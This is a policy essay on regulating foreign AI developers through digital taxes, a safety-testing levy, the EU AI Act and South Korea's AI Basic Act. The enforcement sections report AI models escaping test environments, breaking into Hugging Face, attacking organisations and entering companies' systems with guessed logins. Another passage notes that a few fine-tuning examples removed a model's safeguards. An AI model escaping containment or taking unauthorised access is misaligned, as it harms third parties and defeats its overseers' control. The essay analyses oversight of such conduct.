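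The threats grew in 2026. In April the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke of "certain Section 301 potential actions in draft" against several countries (Hubacker, 2026, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*). The same month, President Trump threatened Britain with a "big tariff" (Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). On 26 June he promised an immediate 100 per cent tariff, overriding existing trade deals, on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*).

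It is hard to know how seriously to take the last threat. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs President Trump imposed under emergency powers, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. Section 301 tariffs can last longer but require an investigation first. The Trade Representative is clearly willing to use Section 301. In November 2026, USTR (2026) ruled against 14 economies under it over excess manufacturing capacity, a complaint unrelated to digital taxes.

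Trade agreements have been a quieter and perhaps more effective tool. Hebous and colleagues list nine that the United States had completed by May 2026, with Malaysia, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Argentina, Bangladesh, Taiwan, Indonesia and Ecuador. In each, the partner promises not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". The words "in fact" matter most, because a tax with neutral wording and a high threshold can still fall almost entirely on American companies. The agreements also set the tariff rate the partner faces, so a government that breaks the promise risks higher tariffs on its exports.

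The European Union, by contrast, is considering a digital tax across the whole union. The tax is part of a plan for the EU's next long-term budget, which the European Council's president, António Costa, presented on 21 November 2026, according to the European Council's *Multiannual Financial Framework* (2026). EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026) describes a rate of 3 per cent for companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million in the EU. After the EU's leaders met on 26 November, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the tax had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026).

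A new EU tax needs the agreement of every member state, so broad support isn't enough. Kitson (2026), in *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, names Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands as reluctant, and reports that the US State Department rejects any such tax. Negotiators hope to discuss the detailed law in 2027.

### Why some taxes lasted

The pressure over these taxes came from the companies' home state, and the companies themselves don't seem to have been the main obstacle. HMRC has found no avoidance or fraud, and it has never had to use the plans it drew up for companies without a British presence that might refuse to pay. Hebous and colleagues report that compliance is generally high where the thresholds are high, because the few companies affected are well known and have large tax departments.

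Tax rates do not explain which taxes survived, since France and Canada both chose 3 per cent and only France kept its tax. Careful wording also explains little. India's levy openly named foreign suppliers, which made it easy to attack, but the United States also condemned the British tax, which treats all nationalities alike. Nepal has a levy very like India's, charging 2 per cent to foreign suppliers only, and it remains in force, probably because Nepal's market is too small to concern the United States.

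Dependence on the home state's market explains more. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so breaking off trade talks was a severe threat. Britain and France sell a far larger share of their goods elsewhere, and France belongs to the EU, which negotiates on trade as a bloc. Timing probably mattered too. Britain and France were already collecting their taxes when the 2021 truce was agreed, and the revenue became harder to give up each year. Canada faced its worst threat three days before the first payment was due, when its budget did not yet rely on the tax and the companies faced a single bill for three years.

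The four countries' experiences suggest that a host state should introduce a charge on foreign AI developers early, keep it small at first and avoid charging for past years. They also suggest that a country that depends on exports to the developers' home state should not act alone. Four countries are too few to prove any of this, and the threats of 2025 cannot explain why India dropped its 2020 levy, because it did so before President Trump returned to office.

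### A levy as a safety tool

None of the existing taxes is designed to change how a company behaves. Most would also not cover a large part of the AI business, because a chatbot subscription is neither advertising nor a marketplace. However, a company whose chatbot shows advertisements would probably owe tax on that income, and a chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine.

Proposals to tax AI directly have begun to appear, and Hebous and colleagues remark that who ends up bearing the cost matters for these taxes too. One of the better-known proposals came from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who in May 2025 suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue. Governments would redistribute the proceeds to soften the loss of jobs. The tax was not meant to fund or encourage safety evaluations.

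A flat levy would not improve safety by itself. At a rate of 3 per cent, a developer with $100 million of local revenue pays $3 million whether it tests its models thoroughly or not at all. The levy corresponds to a virtual tax in Jain and Rao's satellite model, which raises money but does not change how much debris each satellite produces.

A host state could instead waive the levy for any developer that submits safety evaluations. Let $t$ be the rate, $R$ the developer's yearly revenue in the host state and $C$ the yearly cost of the tests. The developer saves $tR$ by testing and spends $C$, so testing pays only if

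$$R > \frac{C}{t}$$

With a levy of 3 per cent and tests that cost $2 million, the dividing line is $2 million divided by 0.03, or about $67 million.

| Local revenue | Levy at 3% | Cost of tests | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.3 million | $2 million | Pay the levy |
| $50 million | $1.5 million | $2 million | Pay the levy |
| $100 million | $3 million | $2 million | Test |
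| $1 billion | $30 million | $2 million | Test |

Large developers would test their models, while small ones would pay the tax instead. That is a poor result if the small developers are the careless ones. Revenue is also a bad measure of danger, because a model that can help someone make a nerve agent is equally dangerous whether its developer earns $10 million or $1 billion in the country.

A developer that passed the levy on to its customers would still have an incentive to test, although passing on the existing taxes undermines them as a way to tax companies' profits. A developer that adds 3 per cent to its bills still pays that 3 per cent to the government. If it tests and the levy is waived, it can keep the surcharge or drop it and undercut its rivals. Either way, the waiver is worth about $tR$ to the developer.

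Raising the rate lowers the local revenue above which testing costs less than the charge. At 10 per cent, that threshold is $20 million, but a charge that high would drive out some developers with thin margins and provoke their home states. A minimum charge of $2.5 million would make testing cheaper for every developer that stays, but many small suppliers would leave because the tests would cost more than they earn locally.

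Reducing the cost of the tests works better. If a developer has already run them for another country and needs only $60,000 to prepare and file the results, the local revenue above which testing costs less than a 3 per cent levy falls from $67 million to $2 million. The host state could also spend the levy on its own tests. Twenty small suppliers with $20 million each in local revenue would pay a total of $12 million a year, enough for six sets of tests at $2 million each, and the regulator could choose the six models that worried it most.

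A sensible rule would also grant the waiver for running a set procedure and reporting the results honestly, good or bad, and leave dangerous results to a separate rule. If any report earned the waiver, developers would submit the cheapest one that qualified, and if the model had to pass, they would have a reason to choose easy questions. Even under the sensible rule, some developers would rather pay the tax than put a bad result on file, because they would weigh the tax against both the expense of testing and the harm they fear from disclosure.

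Home states might find a waivable levy harder to challenge than a digital services tax. The largest American developers could avoid paying by filing their tests, and most of those who paid would be smaller suppliers from any country. A government bound by one of the nine trade agreements would have a reasonable case that the levy does not discriminate in law or in fact. That case would be much weaker if the government copied the usual thresholds and exempted every developer with worldwide revenue below €750 million, since few of its own developers would have to test or pay.

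### Suppliers that are hard to charge

The companies that have promptly paid Britain's digital tax mostly have British offices, staff and bank accounts. Many countries with these taxes also make a group's local companies jointly liable for its bill. That rule doesn't help when an AI developer has no local company, and courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's taxes.

India's 2016 levy suggests one way round this. The local customer withheld the money before paying the foreign supplier, so the government never had to pursue anybody abroad. A hospital that buys a chatbot service could do the same. Individual subscribers cannot reasonably be expected to, but card companies and app stores could deduct 3 per cent from the payments they pass on to the developer. They would need to know which payments were for AI services. A local company that resells the model inside its own app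 would have to withhold the levy from what it pays the developer. A waiver would be easy to add, because the regulator could tell whoever withholds the levy to stop once the developer had filed its tests.

Withholding fails when there is no payment, as with a free open-weight model. Companies that re-host such models earn money, but the levy would give them little reason to test. A cloud company that earns $80 million, split equally among 50 models, would owe $48,000 on each, far less than the $2 million it costs to test one. So it would pay the levy on all 50 unless several hosts shared the cost of testing the most popular models. People who run a model on their own computers would owe nothing.

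## The European Union's rules for foreign general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires safety evaluations and incident reports from any developer that puts a powerful enough model on the EU market, whereas a developer can pay a digital services tax without testing anything. American and Chinese developers have the same duties as Mistral, a French developer. The proposed EU Space Act would let the European Commission accept another country's rules as equivalent, but the AI Act has no such procedure for these models, so the Commission's AI Office supervises foreign developers.

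### When the Act reaches a developer abroad

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video.

The rules apply to a developer when it places such a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges for the model. The guidelines' examples include selling access through an API (an interface through which other companies' programs send requests to the model), releasing a chatbot on a website or in an app store, and uploading the model to a public download site. A company in Toronto that uploads an open-weight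 model to such a site has therefore normally placed it on the EU market, even if it earns nothing there.

Under the guidelines, the rules also cover a model used only internally if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. An American lender that used its own unreleased model to assess loan applications from Germany could be covered.

Before placing a model on the EU market, a developer outside the EU must give a written mandate to an authorised representative inside it. The representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documents and met its duties, keeps the documents for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. The AI Act does not require the representative to be able to switch a model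 off, whereas the FCC requires the American contact for a satellite ground station to be able to stop transmissions. Only the developer can be fined under the Act for breaching the model rules.

### Duties for the most powerful models

The Act requires all providers (the companies responsible for models) to document how they built the model and give useful information to businesses that build on it. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as the Hellenic Copyright Organization (OPI) notes. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale danger from the most capable models.

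The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so a dangerous model trained with less compute is not necessarily exempt. One criterion for designation is reach in the EU, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users there.

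A provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the computers that run it against attack.

The deadlines for incident reports come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet their duties. The Act itself does not specify a number of days.

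| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that.

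The second row of the table has no exact counterpart in the Act, which defines a serious incident by the resulting harm and does not list cybersecurity breaches separately. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that it need not report a break-in that caused no deaths, damage or rights violations. The Act's definition also leaves out near misses, which are often the least harmful way to learn about a danger.

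### Who signed the Code

Independent experts finished the Code in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the Code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. One that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. The Commission has warned that it may send such developers more requests for information, so signing can make access to the EU market easier.

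The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included about two dozen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

Signatures to the code of practice are a poor measure of the EU's leverage, because Meta must obey the Act even though it refused to sign. xAI's choice is more informative. It accepted the chapter on safety evaluations and incident reports but objected to the one on copyright, which suggests that testing was the easier condition to accept. Most of the signatories with the largest models were already running safety tests, while copyright rules can limit what a developer trains on.

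### Fines, access and recall

The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*). The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

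Because the fine depends on worldwide turnover, it can exceed what a developer earns in the EU. This changes the earlier calculation of when compliance pays, which assumed that exclusion was the only penalty. If $F$ is the fine, a developer gains from complying when

$$C < p\left[(1-L)V + F\right]$$

where $C$ is the cost of complying, $p$ the chance of detection, $L$ the leakage and $V$ the value of the market. In the earlier example with a 10 per cent chance of detection, the developer would accept a cost of up to $6 million to avoid exclusion alone. If its worldwide turnover is $2 billion, the maximum fine is $60 million, and the limit doubles to $12 million.

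The Commission is also better equipped than most regulators to handle the problem of detection. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission require access to a model through an API, to its source code and parameters, and to the computers that host it. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off the logs that would record what evaluators do, so that the developer can't see their questions and prepare the model for them. Outside experts may carry out the evaluations, but the Commission must consider any contracts they had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

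The strongest sanction is removal from the market. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. A fine takes longer. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose the fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which reproduces the regulation.

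A developer with no assets in the EU could ignore a fine, but it could still lose its European business customers if ordered to leave the market.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office already faced a difficult case when its powers began. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog post.

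If Benifei is right, incident reporting failed in one of its first serious cases. OpenAI had signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. It may have judged that the deadline didn't apply to a model being tested, or it may have filed a confidential report that Benifei didn't know about.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler is a partner in Prighter, a company that acts as EU representative for AI developers. The AI Office expected developers to have prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or adopted another way of complying. It also asked developers whose models pose systemic risk about their safety duties.

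More than 30 providers received requests, according to the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went mainly to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. Apparently a good number of developers had still not published this summary a year after the requirement took effect, though it is fairly undemanding.

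The Commission's language became sharper in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A week later Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

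The EU's AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had voluntarily provided about their incidents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The same article quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the office was asking the most advanced developers about external evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. In November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* added that the two companies had to list every case in which a model had escaped containment, say whether any case affected the EU, and report what they had changed afterwards.

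Formal proceedings against both companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. After four months, the EU had therefore obtained many documents from foreign developers but had not fined either company over the escapes.

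The Act may not cover the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified this as the main legal question, and several lawyers doubt that it does. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies were testing when their models escaped. The Commission can answer that providers must also assess risks from a model's development, and that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Much may depend on whether the models were already on sale in the EU. Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not say which versions were available there.

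The outcome matters for any country that uses market access as leverage, because a condition that begins when a supplier enters the market protects people only from the products it sells. Hugging Face needed protection from a model that was still being tested, and a developer can test a model for months before offering it to anyone.

The AI Office is also short of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, about one for each provider that received a request. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number of staff working on AI safety at 40. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Outside experts can fill part of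 the gap.

The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not its rules for general-purpose models. Under an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 when the system is part of a product that other safety laws cover. Only eight member states had reportedly named a contact point for national enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. National authorities will supervise many of the products that European companies build on foreign models, so their delay also weakens the EU's leverage over those models.

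### When a developer keeps Europeans out

A foreign developer might try to avoid all these duties by geofencing the EU. That works for its own services, but another company could still build the model into a product and sell it to Europeans. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer's duties in that case depend on what it allowed.

The developer normally remains the provider, even if it handed the model over outside the EU and somebody else brought it in. It can avoid this only by excluding, "in a clear and unequivocal way", both use of the model in the EU and its integration into products meant for the EU market. If another company ignores the exclusion, it becomes the provider and takes on the duties for the model. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which may eventually read the Act differently.

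Companies also modify models, usually by training them a little further on their own data. Under the guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if this extra training takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For an ordinary model, the company's duties cover only the modification. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and meet the heavier safety duties.

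Suppose an American developer has trained a model with $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, well above the threshold for systemic risk. A software company in Lisbon with a turnover of €8 million builds the model into an accounting assistant and sells it in Portugal. A third of the original training compute is $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

| What the two companies do | Probable provider |
|---|---|
| The developer's contract allows products for the EU | The American developer |
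| The developer blocks Europeans from its own chatbot, but its contract is silent about other companies' products | The American developer |
| The contract forbids any use in the EU, including in products, and the Lisbon company ignores this | The Lisbon company |
| The contract allows EU products, and the Lisbon company trains the model further with $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations | The American developer |
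| The same, but with $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations | The Lisbon company for the modified model, the American developer for the original |

In the third case, the Lisbon company could not comply, because it would have to summarise training data it has never seen and protect a model that runs on somebody else's servers. It would risk a fine of up to €15 million, nearly twice its turnover, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate. The sensible choice would be to use a different model. Hacker and colleagues' idea of regulating the local businesses that build on foreign models works well here because the company can switch.

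The fifth case will be rare. If a rented chip does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations take almost 14 million chip-hours, or about $28 million at $2 an hour. The threshold is high enough to exempt small companies that adapt a model for accountants or dentists, which seems appropriate.

But the amount of extra training is a poor measure of the danger it creates. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, stripped the safeguards from a commercial OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. A company that did the same to a powerful open-weight model would use far less than a third of the original computing power, so the original developer would remain responsible for a model whose behaviour somebody else had changed. A better rule might also transfer responsibility after any modification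 that removes safeguards, although an authority would find this harder to measure than computing power.

Re-hosting raises a similar problem. If a developer has released an open-weight model with no restriction on European use, a cloud company that runs it unchanged for customers in the EU doesn't become its provider. The duties stay with the developer, who may earn nothing from those customers. If the developer has excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product takes over the duties. It is less clear whether a cloud company that sells only access to the model does too, because the guidelines refer to building the model into a system.

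Some developers exclude the EU in their licences. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, grants no rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there, but it lets those people use products that contain the model. A company in Texas may therefore build Llama 4 into an app and sell it in France. This is hardly a clear and unequivocal exclusion, so Meta would probably remain the provider. Its duties would start in August 2027 because it released the model before the rules began to apply.

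Tencent, a Chinese company, wrote a stricter licence for its Hunyuan video model. It does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea, and it forbids using the model or its output there. These terms come much closer to what the Commission's guidelines require and may relieve Tencent of its duties, but people in Europe can still download the files.

### Do companies adopt EU rules worldwide?

If foreign developers respond to the AI Act by changing their models worldwide, the EU's leverage extends well beyond users in the EU. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies that must meet strict EU rules often find it simplest to follow them everywhere, and other governments often copy the rules.

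A company will follow an EU rule worldwide if keeping a separate European version of its product costs more per year than it would gain by ignoring the rule elsewhere. Suppose a separate version costs $3 million a year. The company would label AI-made images everywhere if doing so lost it $1 million a year in sales outside the EU, but it would limit training data only for its European version if applying that limit elsewhere would cost it $200 million a year.

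For a safety evaluation of the underlying model, $G$ is close to zero. Once a developer has tested a model for the EU, it would save nothing by excluding Brazil from the evaluation. Any flaw it fixes in the model is also fixed for users in Brazil, unless it fixes only the European version.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this reasoning to the draft AI Act. They tentatively forecast that parts of the EU's rules would spread both through companies and through other countries' laws. They thought large American technology firms with high-risk systems were the most likely to adopt the rules worldwide. The forecast was published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission's original proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models.

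The argument's central case is still untested because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027. Most of the evidence so far comes from general-purpose models, where the argument should apply at least as well.

Safety frameworks only partly fit the forecast. The largest Western developers publish frameworks that explain which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, and they apply these to their models worldwide. But Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, before the Act was in force. The Code's drafters borrowed from this practice, so at least some of the influence ran from the companies to Brussels. The EU made the practice harder to abandon and added deadlines, outside evaluation and a regulator who can ask questions. Users outside the EU benefit from the tests, but the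 detailed reports go to the AI Office.

Labels on AI-made content may be a clearer example. The Act has required machine-readable marks on such content since August 2026, with a transition until December for systems already on the market. 高 reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling. OpenAI, a signatory, uses two complementary marking systems and has extended them to audio. Marking every file is probably easier than working out which ones will end up in Europe, so $K$ is large and $G$ is small.

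Other governments have copied the EU to some extent. South Korea has passed a broad AI law that, like the EU's, requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Similar wording doesn't prove that the EU influenced these laws, since governments facing the same problem may reach the same answer.

When a company releases a product late in Europe or not at all, that is evidence against the forecast, because the company has chosen to treat the EU separately. Several well-known AI products arrived there months after their first release.

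| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Wait | Law linked to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Data protection |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None stated |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition |
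| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | None stated |

The delays show that companies can and do treat the European market separately, but they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to safety evaluations. All five products had reached the EU before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The known legal causes of the delays are the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. Those laws affect what data a company may use and how its products must work with those of rivals, which can cost it far more than a test. The companies evidently considered the EU market worth the trouble, since they eventually released all five products there.

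Meta's licence is stronger evidence of a lasting split. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its models that handle images as well as text from the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. A company that can't tell what a rule will require can't compare the cost of complying with the value of the market, and withholding the product is an easy way to wait. Clearer guidelines might persuade Meta to release some of these models in the EU, although enforcement could also give developers new reasons to stay away.

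Critics argued from the start that the Act's effect outside Europe would be narrow. Engler (2022), in *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect*, expected uniform rules mainly for international platforms and for products sold in the same form everywhere. Much other AI software, such as hiring tools, is tailored to each customer or country, so a company can comply in Europe without changing its products elsewhere.

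The case for fragmentation has become stronger since then. Geofences and licences let a developer exclude the EU without building a second version, which reduces $K$ to the revenue it gives up there. For a free open-weight model, that revenue may be zero. The American government's threats over digital taxes also show that a home state may punish a host state for burdening its companies. The EU's decision to postpone the high-risk rules gives other governments less reason to copy them soon.

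Fragmentation looks most likely for open-weight models and for product features that are expensive to offer under EU law. It looks much less likely for tests of paid models, because a developer needs to run them only once and they protect a large source of income. The proceedings over the escaped models could provide the best evidence so far. If the Commission makes OpenAI or Anthropic strengthen the containment of models during testing, the company will probably have to make the change in the United States, where it does most of that testing. People outside Europe would also benefit, since an escaped model can attack a computer anywhere.

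## South Korea's local-representative rule, and smaller markets acting together

Few countries have a market worth as much to AI developers as the EU's. South Korea, with about 52 million people, is a more typical host state. Its AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The act requires large foreign companies to name a representative in Korea whom the government can deal with. The fines are very small, and by August 2026 only one foreign developer had completed the paperwork.

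### Who needs a representative, and what for

A foreign AI company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of four conditions, which 정 and 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, take from the Act's enforcement decree:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services in the previous year;
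- an average of at least 1 million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- a past fine for ignoring an order from the Ministry of Science and ICT to suspend or correct something.

The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, converts the two revenue thresholds to $662 million and $6.6 million. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* criticizes them for shielding "all but the largest global tech giants". That is true of the first threshold but hardly of the second, which a company reaches with 27,500 subscribers each paying $20 a month.

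The representative submits the results of the developer's safety measures to the ministry. It also asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is "high-impact", the Act's term for AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in areas such as hiring, lending and medical devices. For high-impact systems, it helps the developer meet the extra duties and checks that the documents are accurate and up to date. The representative can have any nationality, but needs a Korean address and enough Korean to deal with officials. As 정 and 이 explain, the Act treats any breach of the law by the representative in this work as the developer's own.

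The safety duties apply to far fewer companies. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) lists three conditions a system must meet to be covered: its training took at least $10^{26}$ operations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and its risks could have broad and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so the developer of a model trained with $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations has safety duties in Europe but not in Korea. When Park wrote, no Korean model reached Korea's threshold, and outside estimates put only a few American models above it. Korea also seems to have no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold.

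A developer whose system meets all three tests must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents. It must then submit the results to the ministry, which can specify the details by official notice. The article of the Act imposing these duties doesn't name particular tests or set a deadline for reporting an individual accident. The ministry may therefore know a lot about how a developer manages risk but learn of an accident from the press rather than from the developer.

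Korea isn't unusually lenient in this. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the EU and nineteen other places that have some influence over AI but no frontier developer. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Only 22 per cent of all the provisions they mapped were in binding law.

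### A fine worth three hours of revenue

A company that lacks a required representative faces a fine of 20 million won, about $13,000. According to 정 and 이, the fine is the same for a first breach as for a third. For high-impact systems, Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about $20,000, which applies only if the company ignores a corrective order.

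A developer with annual revenue of 100 billion won in Korea, or about $66 million, would earn enough to cover the maximum Korean fine of 30 million won in less than three hours. A developer with a tenth of that revenue would need little more than a day. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a worldwide turnover of 1 trillion won could face a fine of 3 per cent, or 30 billion won, which is a thousand times the Korean maximum.

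The penalty can't explain why anybody complies, because having a representative could easily cost more than not having one. If a law firm charges $50,000 a year, a developer that thinks only about money would rather pay the $13,000 penalty every year, even if the ministry were certain to catch it.

Continued access to the Korean market is worth far more to the developer than a 20 million won fine, but the Act gives the ministry little power to withhold it. The ministry can order a company to suspend something, but the penalty for refusing is another small fine. To close the market, the government would have to block the service or stop local businesses from buying it. Any leverage therefore comes from what the developer wants from Korea in future. OpenAI, for example, signed an agreement with the same ministry in October 2025 on AI in the public sector, training and data centres. A company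 with plans like that has reasons besides avoiding a fine to stay on good terms with the ministry.

The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate companies and impose even the small fines only in serious cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations. The duties have applied since January, and an official told Son, a reporter for DigitalToday, that only the punishment is deferred.

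### What foreign developers did

In the spring of 2026, Son found that only Anthropic had reported a representative to the ministry. It named Anthropic Korea LLC, its Korean company, and a legal executive at its headquarters. OpenAI said it would also comply. In August, 이나연 (2026) reported in ZDNet Korea, in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐*, that Anthropic was still the only one. Google had applied and was correcting its application, and OpenAI had not finished. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to ask about the delay.

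Some of the delay may come from real uncertainty about which companies the duty covers. It applies to those without an address or office in Korea, and several of the big developers have Korean subsidiaries. The ministry holds that having a subsidiary doesn't settle the matter if the foreign headquarters runs the service. Companies were also unsure how much authority to give a representative. The official who spoke to Son said companies worried less about the penalty than about how compliance would affect their contracts and their position under international law.

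People in the industry told 이나연 that the companies had been talking to the ministry since before the Act took effect, so appointing a formal representative didn't seem urgent. Some companies were apparently waiting to see whether the rules would change. A bill from May 2026 would give priority to a developer's own Korean company as representative and require a named contact who is always reachable.

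South Korea's data protection law has a similar rule. Since October 2025, it has required a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary to name that subsidiary as its representative. The regulator told 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to switch from the law firms or other companies they had been using by 2 April 2026. OpenAI met this rule a day before the deadline by updating its privacy policy, but four months later it was still working on the other representative rule.

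The deadline seems to be the main difference. Another is that under the privacy law, a company names its representative in its privacy policy and files nothing with the regulator. A third rule will soon provide more evidence. On 18 November 2026, Korea's competition authority told large foreign platforms to appoint representatives for consumer disputes by 21 January. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, reports that those that don't may face immediate investigation.

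### Did the United States soften the rules?

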